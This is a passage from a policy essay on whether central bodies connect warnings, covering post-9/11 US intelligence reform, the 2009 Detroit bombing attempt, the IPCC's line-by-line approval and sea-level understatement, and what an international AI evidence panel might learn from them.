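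Israel's later experience was similar. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry developed their research units, and Aman set up its own group to argue against prevailing opinion. Before Hamas attacked in October 2023, both Aman and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had been watching Gaza and had concluded that Hamas did not want a war.

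## Did the reforms after 9/11 connect the reports?

After 11 September 2001, American reformers took nearly the opposite course from the Agranat commission. In 2004 Congress put one director above all the intelligence agencies and made one centre mainly responsible for analysing terrorism. Five years later a man carried a bomb onto an airliner bound for Detroit, even though the agencies held reports that could have identified him.

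### Two hijackers

The 9/11 Commission listed ten times between January 2000 and August 2001 when the CIA or the FBI missed a chance to disrupt the plot. Eight of them involved Khalid al Mihdhar or Nawaf al Hazmi, who both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. The agency did not put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI about the visa. When he and his companions flew to Bangkok, the message to officials there arrived too late and the men disappeared. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. The next day Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. In March several people in the unit opened a cable reporting Hazmi's flight, but the officer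 who had handled the case had moved on to other work, and nobody acted.

In May 2001, as reports of a coming attack multiplied, a CIA official on loan to the FBI looked up the old cables. The 9/11 Commission calls him "John". He was thinking about Malaysia and did not check whether any of the men were in the United States.

On 11 June a CIA analyst and two FBI analysts met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the American warship USS Cole in Yemen. One of the FBI analysts, "Jane", showed them photographs from a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why anyone had followed the people in the photographs. "Jane" had found intercept reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting but thought she could not pass them to criminal investigators. "Dave", the CIA analyst, knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer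 it. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. On 13 June Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

That summer "John" asked the other FBI analyst, who was on loan to the CIA's al Qaeda unit, to go through the file again in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and saw at once what it meant. Three days later Hazmi and Mihdhar were both on the watchlist. The request to look for Mihdhar reached the FBI's New York office on 28 August, marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The office assigned it to one agent, who had never had a counterterrorism lead before.

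An investigator from the Cole case wanted to help, but "Jane" told him that "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence from criminal work, forbade it. She had misunderstood the rules. He could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case, and the National Security Agency had already approved passing on its intercepts. On 11 September the agent in New York sent a request for help to Los Angeles.

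Confusion about secrecy did harm, but it can't explain why people inside the CIA read the March cable and did nothing. By the summer of 2001 the two agencies also had staff working in each other's offices, and some of them could see most of the file. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told the Commission that everyone involved was responsible for the case, but the head of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct it. The commissioners compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests without an "attending physician" to coordinate their work.

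The commissioners doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough to prevent the attacks, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other members could not get into the country. Finding them after 23 August would have taken luck as well as skill. But if the FBI had found them, it could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and the commissioners thought that detention alone could have derailed the plot.

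Another case from that August is harder for supporters of a central office to explain. Agents in Minneapolis had detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little knowledge of flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. On 23 August George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, received a briefing entitled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The report had reached the official at the centre of the system weeks before the FBI's own head of counterterrorism heard of it. But Tenet saw no link to al Qaeda, regarded the matter as the FBI's, and did not raise it with the White House. Britain obtained the missing evidence, a report that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp, only on 13 September. This fits Dahl's view that often nobody has yet collected the decisive evidence.

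### The powers that Congress bargained away

President Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on 17 December 2004. It split Tenet's old job between the new Director of National Intelligence and a separate head of the CIA. The Act also made the National Counterterrorism Center the government's main organisation for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism. The 9/11 Commission had wanted the centre to manage cases as well. Congress let it plan joint operations and assign roles in them, but not direct how the agencies carried them out.

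Neary's *Intelligence Reform, 2001–2009* (2010), an article in the CIA's journal by a former member of the Director's staff, describes how the bargaining weakened the new post. The Senate wanted a strong, independent leader. In the House of Representatives, Duncan Hunter, who led the Armed Services Committee, fought to protect intelligence support for troops. This suited Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, who stood to lose some control over intelligence. Bush wanted some change but feared breaking the agencies. The compromise was section 1018 of the Act, which required the president to issue guidelines so that the Director's powers would not "abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of the heads of other departments.

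Fifteen of the 16 agencies at the time belonged to six departments. An agency that disliked one of the Director's initiatives could argue that the initiative infringed on its secretary's powers, and lawyers would then have to study the question. In 2008 Bush revised an executive order so that only a cabinet secretary could make this objection.

The CIA had no department secretary who could shield it from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), but some of its lawyers argued that it did not work for the Director either. In February 2009 Leon Panetta, the nominee to run the agency, gave several evasive answers before conceding to a senator that "the DNI is my boss".

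The Director had more say over the agencies' budgets than Tenet, but less than the title suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) records an estimate that the defence secretary controlled about 85% of intelligence spending before the reform. To move money between programmes, the Director needs the approval of the White House budget office and must consult the heads of the departments affected, according to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. In 2007 Michael McConnell, the second Director, reportedly complained that he had no direct line authority over any agency except the CIA.

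Weak law was only part of the problem. McConnell admitted that his powers were stronger than those of the old Directors of Central Intelligence, and that the new leadership had not issued guidance explaining them. The House intelligence committee was disappointed that he had not been more directive. By 2011, no president had issued the section 1018 guidelines. The Congressional Research Service reports one explanation, that no Director had pushed a department hard enough for it to ask for them.

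Neary blamed the early leaders for failing to define what the office was for. He also blamed a move to an air base on the far side of Washington, through which the office lost at least a tenth of its staff, partly because few people wanted the commute. He thought the office had become larger than the small coordinating staff it replaced but "only a little better".

### The bombing attempt of 25 December 2009

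Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a hidden bomb as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam descended into Detroit. The device caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him. He and two other passengers were hurt. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, a Yemen-based branch of al-Qaeda, had organised the plot.

The White House (2010) published a review on 7 January. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) followed in May, with most of its detail classified. The table combines the public parts of both reports.

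| What the government held | Who had it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| His father's warning to the American embassy in Nigeria on 18 November about extremists and a planned trip to Yemen | State Department, CIA, National Counterterrorism Center | Embassy officials wanted him on the No Fly list, but staff in Washington entered him only in a general database |
| A CIA intelligence report relevant to him | CIA, National Counterterrorism Center | Other agencies received it only after the attack |
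| Fragments about a partly identified man with links to the Yemeni group | National Security Agency; analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | Nobody matched them to the father's warning |
| Signs that the group wanted to attack the United States | Analysts at several agencies | Analysts concentrated on attacks they expected in Yemen |
| A record of his valid American visa | State Department | A misspelled name hid it at first, and nobody revoked the visa |

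The committee counted 14 failures. Six were failures to search for or connect reports, mostly at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. Three concerned distribution or access: CIA staff did not send reports to all the right offices inside the agency, other agencies did not receive the CIA report in time, and a wrong setting on an FBI analyst's computer account kept the analyst from seeing reports already in the bureau's systems. Two concerned the watchlists and one concerned the visa. The National Security Agency also missed chances to collect more, and analysts at several agencies were focused on Yemen.

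People who had worked on these problems disagreed about whether poor information sharing was still to blame. The White House, reviewing its own officials, concluded that it "does not appear to have contributed". Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, the chairmen of the 9/11 Commission, had helped design the system, and they also told Congress that the failure was in analysis, not sharing, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). But the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that CIA material and intercepts "never reached the proper places".

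Both accounts are partly right. Some offices did not get the information they needed, but the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center did. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr wrote, in additional views printed with the committee's report, that "either agency could have connected them". They also wrote that the centre was the only agency with access to every intelligence database and to law enforcement information.

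Nobody at the centre had the job of using that access on a case like this. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. Its watchlisting staff processed the information that arrived but did not look for more, much as the National Security Agency had waited for somebody to ask about Hazmi. The centre told the committee that "no one entity" in the intelligence community had sole responsibility for connecting dots, although Congress had passed the 2004 Act to give one organisation that primary role.

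The government had deliberately given the CIA and the centre overlapping duties, so that one would catch what the other missed. As with any parallel review, this works only if the two tend to miss different things. In December 2009 both were concentrating on Yemen, and both missed the same man.

Linking the reports was also harder than it looks in hindsight. The reports about Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and nobody could have predicted the attack from his father's warning alone. Analysts had to search several databases separately and rely on memory to link the results. The centre could have followed up every warning from a worried parent, but only by spending less time on threats that officials then thought more urgent.

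The White House saw no need for another reorganisation. Instead, the Director's office set up a team at the centre to pursue threats "thoroughly and exhaustively" and identify what other agencies should do about them, the Daily Herald reported. The team resembled the "attending physician" that the 9/11 Commission had asked for nearly six years earlier. A central body for AI would need something similar, because even if it received every developer's test results, somebody would still have to follow up a worrying one until the developer had explained the result or fixed the problem.

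### Fusion centres in states and cities

Local police may meet a plotter before any intelligence agency does. From 2003 state and local governments, with help from federal grants, set up fusion centres where police and other officials share reports with one another and with the federal government. In October 2012, after a two-year inquiry, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report concluding that the centres had threatened civil liberties while doing little to combat terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012).

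The subcommittee's staff examined 610 reports that officers of the Department of Homeland Security had drafted at the centres over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy. Only 94, about 15%, were connected with terrorism, and the department published most of these months after receiving them. The investigators found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres since 2003, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

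These numbers fit Wohlstetter's account of noise. The centres sent Washington many reports, and readers there had to go through about six to find one on terrorism.

However, the sample covers only written reports to a federal department, so it leaves out telephone calls between local officers and FBI agents, and advice that centres gave their own state's police. It might not have included a tip like the New Jersey shop assistant's about Fort Dix. The sample also covers a short period, early in the life of many centres.

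The Department of Homeland Security credited the centres with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee's investigators examined this and several other success stories, and could not confirm that the centres had contributed as much as the department said or that the same help would not have come without them. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that within about a week the full Senate committee above the subcommittee denounced the report and praised the centres' "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

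### How much the reform achieved

The best evidence for the reform would be a list of plots that officials stopped because two agencies had combined their reports, but no such list is public. The White House review referred to "countless" successful efforts to stop plots but named none. Secrecy may require this, but it makes the claim impossible to check. Dahl's list of foiled plots doesn't show how many of the tips behind them also passed through a central office.

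Insiders had mixed opinions of the reforms. Before James Clapper, a retired general, became the fourth Director in August 2010, he told the Senate that he planned no "dramatic change" to the system. Neary agreed that the agencies had improved but thought they were still "fundamentally unreformed".

The evidence is better on access to information. In 2001 the CIA analyst in New York believed he could not answer the FBI's questions, and the FBI analyst believed she could not share intercepts with colleagues. In 2009 the main analysts could see nearly everything. The reform also put the president's daily briefing under the Director, so the CIA no longer controlled it as it had in 2002.

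There is much less evidence that anyone made better use of the reports. The same senators who praised the centre's access wrote that it had failed to understand its main mission. Congress gave the Director more powers in October 2010, including the power to review individual agencies' performance, so the events of 2009 don't show how well the stronger office worked.

### The Director's office in 2026

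The office grew after its first years, and by December 2024 it had five mission centers, for terrorism, counterintelligence, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, foreign influence, and cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) puts the national intelligence budget, which the Director manages, at $76.5 billion for fiscal year 2024. Congress appropriated another $29.8 billion for military intelligence, a budget the Director helps to plan but does not control. Four people served as Director between the start of 2019 and January 2021, two of them only in an acting role.

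In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced deep cuts to her office. Her plan moved the work of three of its five centres, those for proliferation, foreign influence and cyber threats, into other parts of the office. Each of these centres was set up to bring together different agencies' reports on one subject.

In June 2026 The New York Times argued against choosing Bill Pulte as acting Director. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, replied in an article republished by Radio Free that the newspaper should have asked whether the post was needed at all. He argued that the 9/11 Commission had wanted a lean office and got a large one, which drew too many officials away from the agencies that did the work. He called it naive to expect a Director ever to have the influence to move money between agencies. He also thought the Commission had exaggerated the problem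 of information sharing before 9/11 and had paid too little attention to individual failures.

The record supports some of Goodman's argument. Section 1018 and the limits on transferring money left the Director weak against the Pentagon, and in 2000 and 2009 people failed to act on reports they had. Goodman is less convincing on sharing, because the FBI agents in New York would probably have started looking for Mihdhar in June 2001 if "Dave" had told them what he knew.

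Goodman also objects that centralised analysis invites political pressure. That is a reason to move the analysts back to their agencies, but the president would still need somebody to say where the agencies disagreed. When the head of the CIA had that job, the agency favoured its own view of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

The office still existed in October 2026, when President Trump chose its Director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new task force on AI, the Washington Examiner reported.

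## Does an agreed text soften the warning? The climate panel's record

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has almost none of the American agencies' trouble with secrecy. Its authors work mainly from published research, so they don't have to persuade other offices to hand over cables. Its difficulty is reaching agreement, since hundreds of scientists have to settle on a text and governments with opposing interests then go through the summary line by line. Critics of central bodies would expect this process to weaken a warning. That can be checked, because the IPCC keeps many of its drafts and review comments online, and outside reporters have recorded some of the negotiations.

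### How the panel agrees on a text

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Hughes describes their role in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, which draws on research into the IPCC since 2008 and is written for people designing a similar body on drug-resistant infections. Governments decide to commission a report and approve its outline. They also nominate authors, as do observer organisations and the bureau, the elected experts who lead the work. The three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions). Each group has its own bureau members, who choose the authors from the candidates' CVs. Every chapter has two convening authors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC does not pay any of its authors.

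The climate panel's assessment that ran from 2015 to 2023 had more than 700 selected authors, drew on tens of thousands of scientific articles and filled about 8,000 pages, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last. The 2014 mitigation report drew more than 38,000 comments, according to *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) from IISD, a research institute whose reporters follow United Nations environmental talks.

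Authors grade their findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood expresses probability in words, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. This calibrated language lets a minister tell a firm finding from a tentative one. But because agreement counts towards confidence, new evidence of a worse danger can temporarily lower the confidence grade if it makes experts disagree.

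Each working group's report opens with a Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates approve this summary line by line at a meeting that usually lasts about a week, where the authors propose and defend wording. Governments accept the long chapters without negotiating each sentence. Decisions need consensus, although a government that still disagrees can have its view recorded. One of the 2014 authors, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, called the idea of such a session "extraordinary".

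Because the panel works by consensus, every sentence must be acceptable to every active government. Hughes estimates that about 120 governments attend the plenary meetings and about 40 actively take part in decisions. If each of the 40 accepted 98% of the scientists' sentences, and their objections were unrelated, only about 45% of the sentences would get through unchanged. The real share is probably higher, because governments with similar interests object to the same sentences. Most of the remaining sentences are reworded.

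### The sea-level range of 2007

Ice sheets raise the sea by melting on the surface and by flowing into the ocean. By 2007 scientists could calculate the melting fairly well, but the flow, which sometimes becomes much faster, was harder to calculate. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster. The models of the time could reproduce neither event, according to a critique of the IPCC that Grist reprinted. Losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by three to six metres over a few centuries to a few thousand years.

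The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Some ice was already flowing into the sea faster than before, and the panel assumed that the resulting loss would continue unchanged. It calculated that if this loss grew with global temperature instead, the upper end would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The panel left this addition out of the main range and wrote that understanding of these effects was "too limited to assess their likelihood or to give a best estimate".

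The 2007 team had other options, which Keynyn Brysse and three co-authors later set out. It could have used the existing ice models with warnings attached, published several rough estimates side by side, or presented its figures as a probable minimum. Instead it made no forecast of changes in ice flow, which was the least alarming option.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why an earlier consensus about West Antarctica fell apart during work on the 2007 report. New observations were part of the reason, but so were the way the IPCC selected people and the way those people worked together in their writing groups. The observations showed that the ice was moving faster than the models predicted, and as a result the report left the ice out of its forecast.

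The scientists made this cut themselves, before any government delegate saw the final text. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argues that a consensus figure becomes fixed in policymakers' minds, so they neglect the extreme possibilities it leaves out. A climate scientist similarly told IEEE Spectrum that reporters and officials take the published range "as the full story".

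*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a letter from January 2008, rejected the charge that a rush to consensus had led the 2007 authors to understate the risk. Several of them told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible with the evidence they had. The 2007 report included the caveat that "larger values cannot be excluded", which GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* printed beside its chart of the figures. A reader who looked only at the numbers would have missed this warning.

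The IPCC returned to the question in its 2021 report. The table compares the two, but only approximately, because the scenarios and dates differ a little.

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | 1995–2014 to 2100 |
| Lowest emissions | 0.18–0.38 m | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Highest emissions | 0.26–0.59 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Meaning of the range | 5% to 95% of model results | "Likely", at least a 66% chance |
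| Faster ice loss | Could add 0.1–0.2 m in one example; no probability given | Nearly 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" (low confidence) |

For the highest emissions, the 2021 sea-level range starts above the top of the 2007 range. Adding the 2007 report's extra 0.2 metres would have raised the top of its range to 0.79 metres, still slightly below the middle of the 2021 range. By the panel's 2021 estimate, a government that planned its sea walls around the main 2007 figures for high emissions would have built them too low.

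The sentence about two metres is in the 2021 Summary for Policymakers, so governments approved it. The scientists still had low confidence in the processes that would cause such a rise, but they had found a way to tell governments about a danger whose probability they could not agree on. Fourteen years earlier, the 2007 team had managed this only in a caveat.

### What governments cut in 2014

In April 2014 delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the mitigation report. The draft showed how emissions had grown in four groups of countries, from low to high income. The authors explained that income influenced emissions more than any other factor they had assessed, and that researchers used it widely.

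Some developing countries objected that the groups came from the World Bank, that sorting countries by income in one year gave biased results, and that income did not "capture history". Governments were also preparing to negotiate a new climate agreement. According to The Third Pole, developing countries feared the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of how to share the burden of cutting emissions.

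A smaller group argued about the categories for three days. The authors offered to keep similar categories and remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote on method, but several countries refused. On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the working group, told the full meeting that there was no consensus, and the delegates agreed to delete four figures and the related text. Some delegates then asked for the summary at least to point readers to the chapters where the figures remained. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and the references were also deleted.

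The IISD record makes it possible to compare this deletion with other changes that week.

| What the draft contained | What governments approved |
|---|---|
| Four figures on emissions by income group or region | Deleted, with the related text and references |
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in any of the three decades before | "larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period"; average growth rates of 2.2% and 1.3% a year kept |
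| Fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions in 2000–2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share in 2000–2010 |
| More than half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750 came in the last 40 years, with tonnages | "About half", without tonnages |
| Even higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" | Deleted at China's suggestion |
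| Limiting greenhouse gases to a low level needs "fundamental" changes in energy systems | "Large-scale" changes |
| The same low level means cutting emissions by 40–70% by 2050 | Kept, with figures for higher levels added |

Most of the findings stayed in the text, in duller words. Several developing countries wanted the 40–70% cut removed, but it stayed because others insisted that it described the research and did not prescribe a policy. When some delegations attacked the statement on fossil fuels, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would produce a headline about the suppression.

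The material that governments removed completely was mostly about who was responsible. Its loss matters little to a minister who wants to know how dangerous warming is, but a lot to one deciding which countries should cut first. The deleted sentence on higher temperatures is different because it described an uncertain but severe possibility, like the missing ice in 2007. Its removal caused much less argument than that of the income groups.

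*Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reported that three papers in *Science* that July criticised the deletions. David Victor, one of the report's authors, told Carbon Brief that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work, but he stressed that the deleted material remained unchanged in the full report. According to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer maintained that the report and its summaries were "firmly based on the science", though he had wanted wider agreement on how past climate policies had worked.

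The full report kept the income groups, and some governments objected to that as well. The minutes published by the IPCC (2014) list 13 delegations with reservations about the groups, including India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. These reservations are dissent of a sort, but they came from governments that had won the argument against the scientists in Berlin. By contrast, when the State Department objected to the claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes, its analysts recorded a reason to doubt the finding.

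### "Erring on the side of least drama"

The climate scientist James Hansen had already complained of "scientific reticence". Hansen (2007) describes being challenged to name one expert who shared his expectation that the sea would rise by more than a metre this century. He could not immediately name one, although he sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in private conversations and emails.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues turned this complaint into a general hypothesis in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argued that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They drew on earlier comparisons between IPCC projections and what had happened, and on interviews with ozone researchers and West Antarctica specialists between 2008 and 2011, but did not run a new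 statistical test.

The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, which would add to warming.

The interviews suggested that this was because public attacks had made scientists more cautious. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that later IPCC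 authors had also become more careful because the fossil fuel industry had vilified Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses were often more pessimistic than the ones they published.

In signal detection terms, being attacked for a false alarm raises the threshold for issuing the next warning. American intelligence agencies had lowered theirs before the Iraq war, after critics attacked them for missing 9/11. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case of environmentalists attacking scientists for understating a threat, so in their field the only pressure was against overstating one.

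The evidence for a general bias is weaker than the evidence about ice. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke compared all the IPCC's early reports with later observations. The 1990 report had projected too much warming, and its middle projection for sea level was also too high. The next three reports, taken together, were about right on temperature. A 2013 blog post by dana1981, *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think*, defended the temperature projections against sceptics. On hurricanes, the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a separate group of ten experts. James Risbey found that scientists writing on climate change had generally used words such as "catastrophic" and "urgent" with good reason. His result counts against the charge of alarmism, but it does not show understatement.

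The studies that do find understatement also overlap. Several compare the same rise in sea level over much the same years, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist, co-wrote the 2007 critique, the study of West Antarctica and the "least drama" paper. Together, the studies make a good case that the panel understated one danger, the one its models handled worst. They do not justify adding a margin to every IPCC figure, since doing that with temperature would have been a mistake.

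The paper's most important suggestion for anyone designing a central evidence body is that the bias may be stronger in groups than in individual scientists. Soon after the 2007 report, individual researchers estimated sea-level rise of up to two metres, well above the panel's figure. That is only one case, and Brysse and colleagues asked for more research on the question.

### The Himalayan glaciers

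The same 2007 assessment also exaggerated one danger. Its chapter on Asia said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate, but glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. The Japanese government, reviewing a draft, asked how certain the claim was, but the date stayed. In January 2010, after glaciologists had publicly challenged it, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

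Line-by-line approval could not have caught this mistake, because the claim was in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages and never reached the summary. Review failed because there were too many pages and comments for the authors to check every source, and one of the sources had no research behind it.

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its report of August 2010 recommended a stronger management structure, a crisis communication plan, clearer criteria for choosing participants, and consistent language about uncertainty across the working groups. It also recorded complaints from scientists in developing countries that some governments nominated authors for political reasons. In October 2010 the panel adopted new rules for unpublished and non-academic sources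 and a process for correcting errors. In 2011 it added a policy on conflicts of interest and a small executive committee that could act between meetings.

The 2021 sentence about two metres of sea-level rise suggests that the scandal did not make the panel more timid, at least on that subject. The "least drama" hypothesis alone would have predicted more timidity. An agreed process for admitting errors may have helped, since a false alarm is less damaging when the people who raised it can correct it quickly.

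### What approval gains

Hughes defends government involvement, arguing that governments that comment on drafts and negotiate the summary have to learn the subject and come to feel some ownership of the result. The panel's first report, in 1990, gave governments the common scientific basis for negotiating the UN climate convention of 1992. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries have formally used IPCC reports in a five-yearly review of their collective progress. Buck and colleagues note that negotiators usually do not question the findings in an approved summary. A delegate who did would be disputing a text their own government had accepted.

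That commitment covers only the facts, not whether governments act on them. The IPCC's statements on whether people are causing global warming show what governments have been willing to accept.

| Report | What the IPCC concluded |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural; clear detection of a human effect was probably at least ten years away |
| 1995 | The evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate" |
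| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years |
| 2007 | "Very likely" |
| 2013 | Human influence was "extremely likely" (at least 95%) the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2021 | It was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia took part in these approvals, and any of them could have held up the consensus. The sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that consensus always weakens a warning. It does not prove that approval was harmless, because the evidence was also growing stronger and the statements might have become firm sooner without it. Governments accepted increasingly strong claims about the cause of warming, but in 2014 they refused to print a graph of emissions by income group.

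### What could carry over to AI

Climate scientists had decades of measurements before the first IPCC report. The evidence about AI is newer, some of it is secret, and the companies that build the models produce much of it.

The IPCC's graded language would probably carry over best to an AI panel, particularly in the form used in 2021. Experts on AI disagree about the most serious dangers, so a panel that reported only what they agreed on would leave those dangers out, as the 2007 sea-level range left out faster ice flow. The panel could instead say that it has low confidence in a particular disaster but cannot rule it out. It could also label incomplete figures as minimums, an option the 2007 team passed over. For example, if testers had a week with a model and got it to complete a third of their hacking tasks, the panel could report that figure as a minimum, because other people with more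 time might get the model to do more.

Relying on published research would work less well for an AI panel, since companies leave so much unpublished. But a panel that accepted company documents could make the mistake that produced the 2035 date, when one report repeated another and nobody checked where the claim began. The IPCC's 2010 rules on non-academic sources are a better starting point than its original rules, though an AI panel would also need to record whether anyone outside the company had checked each claim.

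Companies are a harder problem. Industry and environmental groups could once speak during the IPCC's line-by-line sessions. At the 1995 meeting, observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in what looked like an attempt to slow the proceedings, and the IPCC then restricted such interventions. Hughes reports that outside organisations can still nominate authors and comment on drafts. AI companies could have the same limited role, with a right to correct errors and point out real secrets but no say over the conclusions. Unlike oil companies, which had an interest in climate science but didn't own its measuring instruments, AI companies own many of the instruments used to study AI, so a panel that offended them could lose its evidence.

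When climate scientists lose an argument over the summary, anyone can still find the deleted figures in their chapters. An AI panel working from secret test results could not offer the same protection, because material cut from its public text might not appear anywhere else. The panel could give governments a confidential version and tell the public where it had left something out, as METR did with its assessment of Anthropic.

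An AI evidence body could do without line-by-line approval more easily than any other feature of the climate panel. Approval comes at the end of a five-to-seven-year cycle, which is far too slow for AI. Governments that are home to the leading companies would also have strong reasons to remove comparisons between models, just as governments removed comparisons between groups of countries in 2014. If one company's model were much more dangerous than the rest, such a comparison might be the warning itself. The existing AI reports leave the final wording to their experts.

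Dropping approval would give up some of the commitment it brings, but perhaps not all. Hughes thinks governments begin to feel ownership earlier, when they help decide what a report should cover and comment on the drafts. An AI panel could ask governments to agree on the questions at the start, let the scientists write the answers, and publish its replies to governments' comments.

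## Can a periodic report keep up with AI? The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The two bodies that now gather published evidence on AI work much faster than the climate panel because their reports do not need line-by-line approval. They still report only periodically, and both have published figures that others have since remeasured, so it is possible to work out how quickly their findings go out of date.

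### Who writes the Safety Report

More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. A combined draft then goes to government-nominated advisers, companies, civil society groups, and senior researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Eighteen companies commented on the second edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility.

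Saudi Arabia, one of the governments that kept references to income groups out of the 2014 climate summary, has a nominee among the advisers, as do China and the European Union. None of these nominees could delete a chart. The drawback is that governments are less committed to the result. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, and a minister who dislikes a finding can reject it without contradicting the country's own delegate. The United States has backed neither this report nor the UN panel.

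The International AI Safety Report notes that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and that most such efforts remain voluntary. It makes no recommendation on whether the law should require such plans.

Government summits have largely set the report's timetable. An interim report came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In October and November 2025 the team added two short "key updates", one on what AI could do and the other on safeguards. The second edition followed in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

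That edition was narrower than the first. It concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable models, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the new UN panel would cover broader concerns. The team also added forecasts and scenarios, using new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

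One of its findings is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bringing these cases together makes them harder to dismiss as excessive caution or advertising than a single company's notice would be, although the companies may have used similar tests.

### What the UN panel does differently

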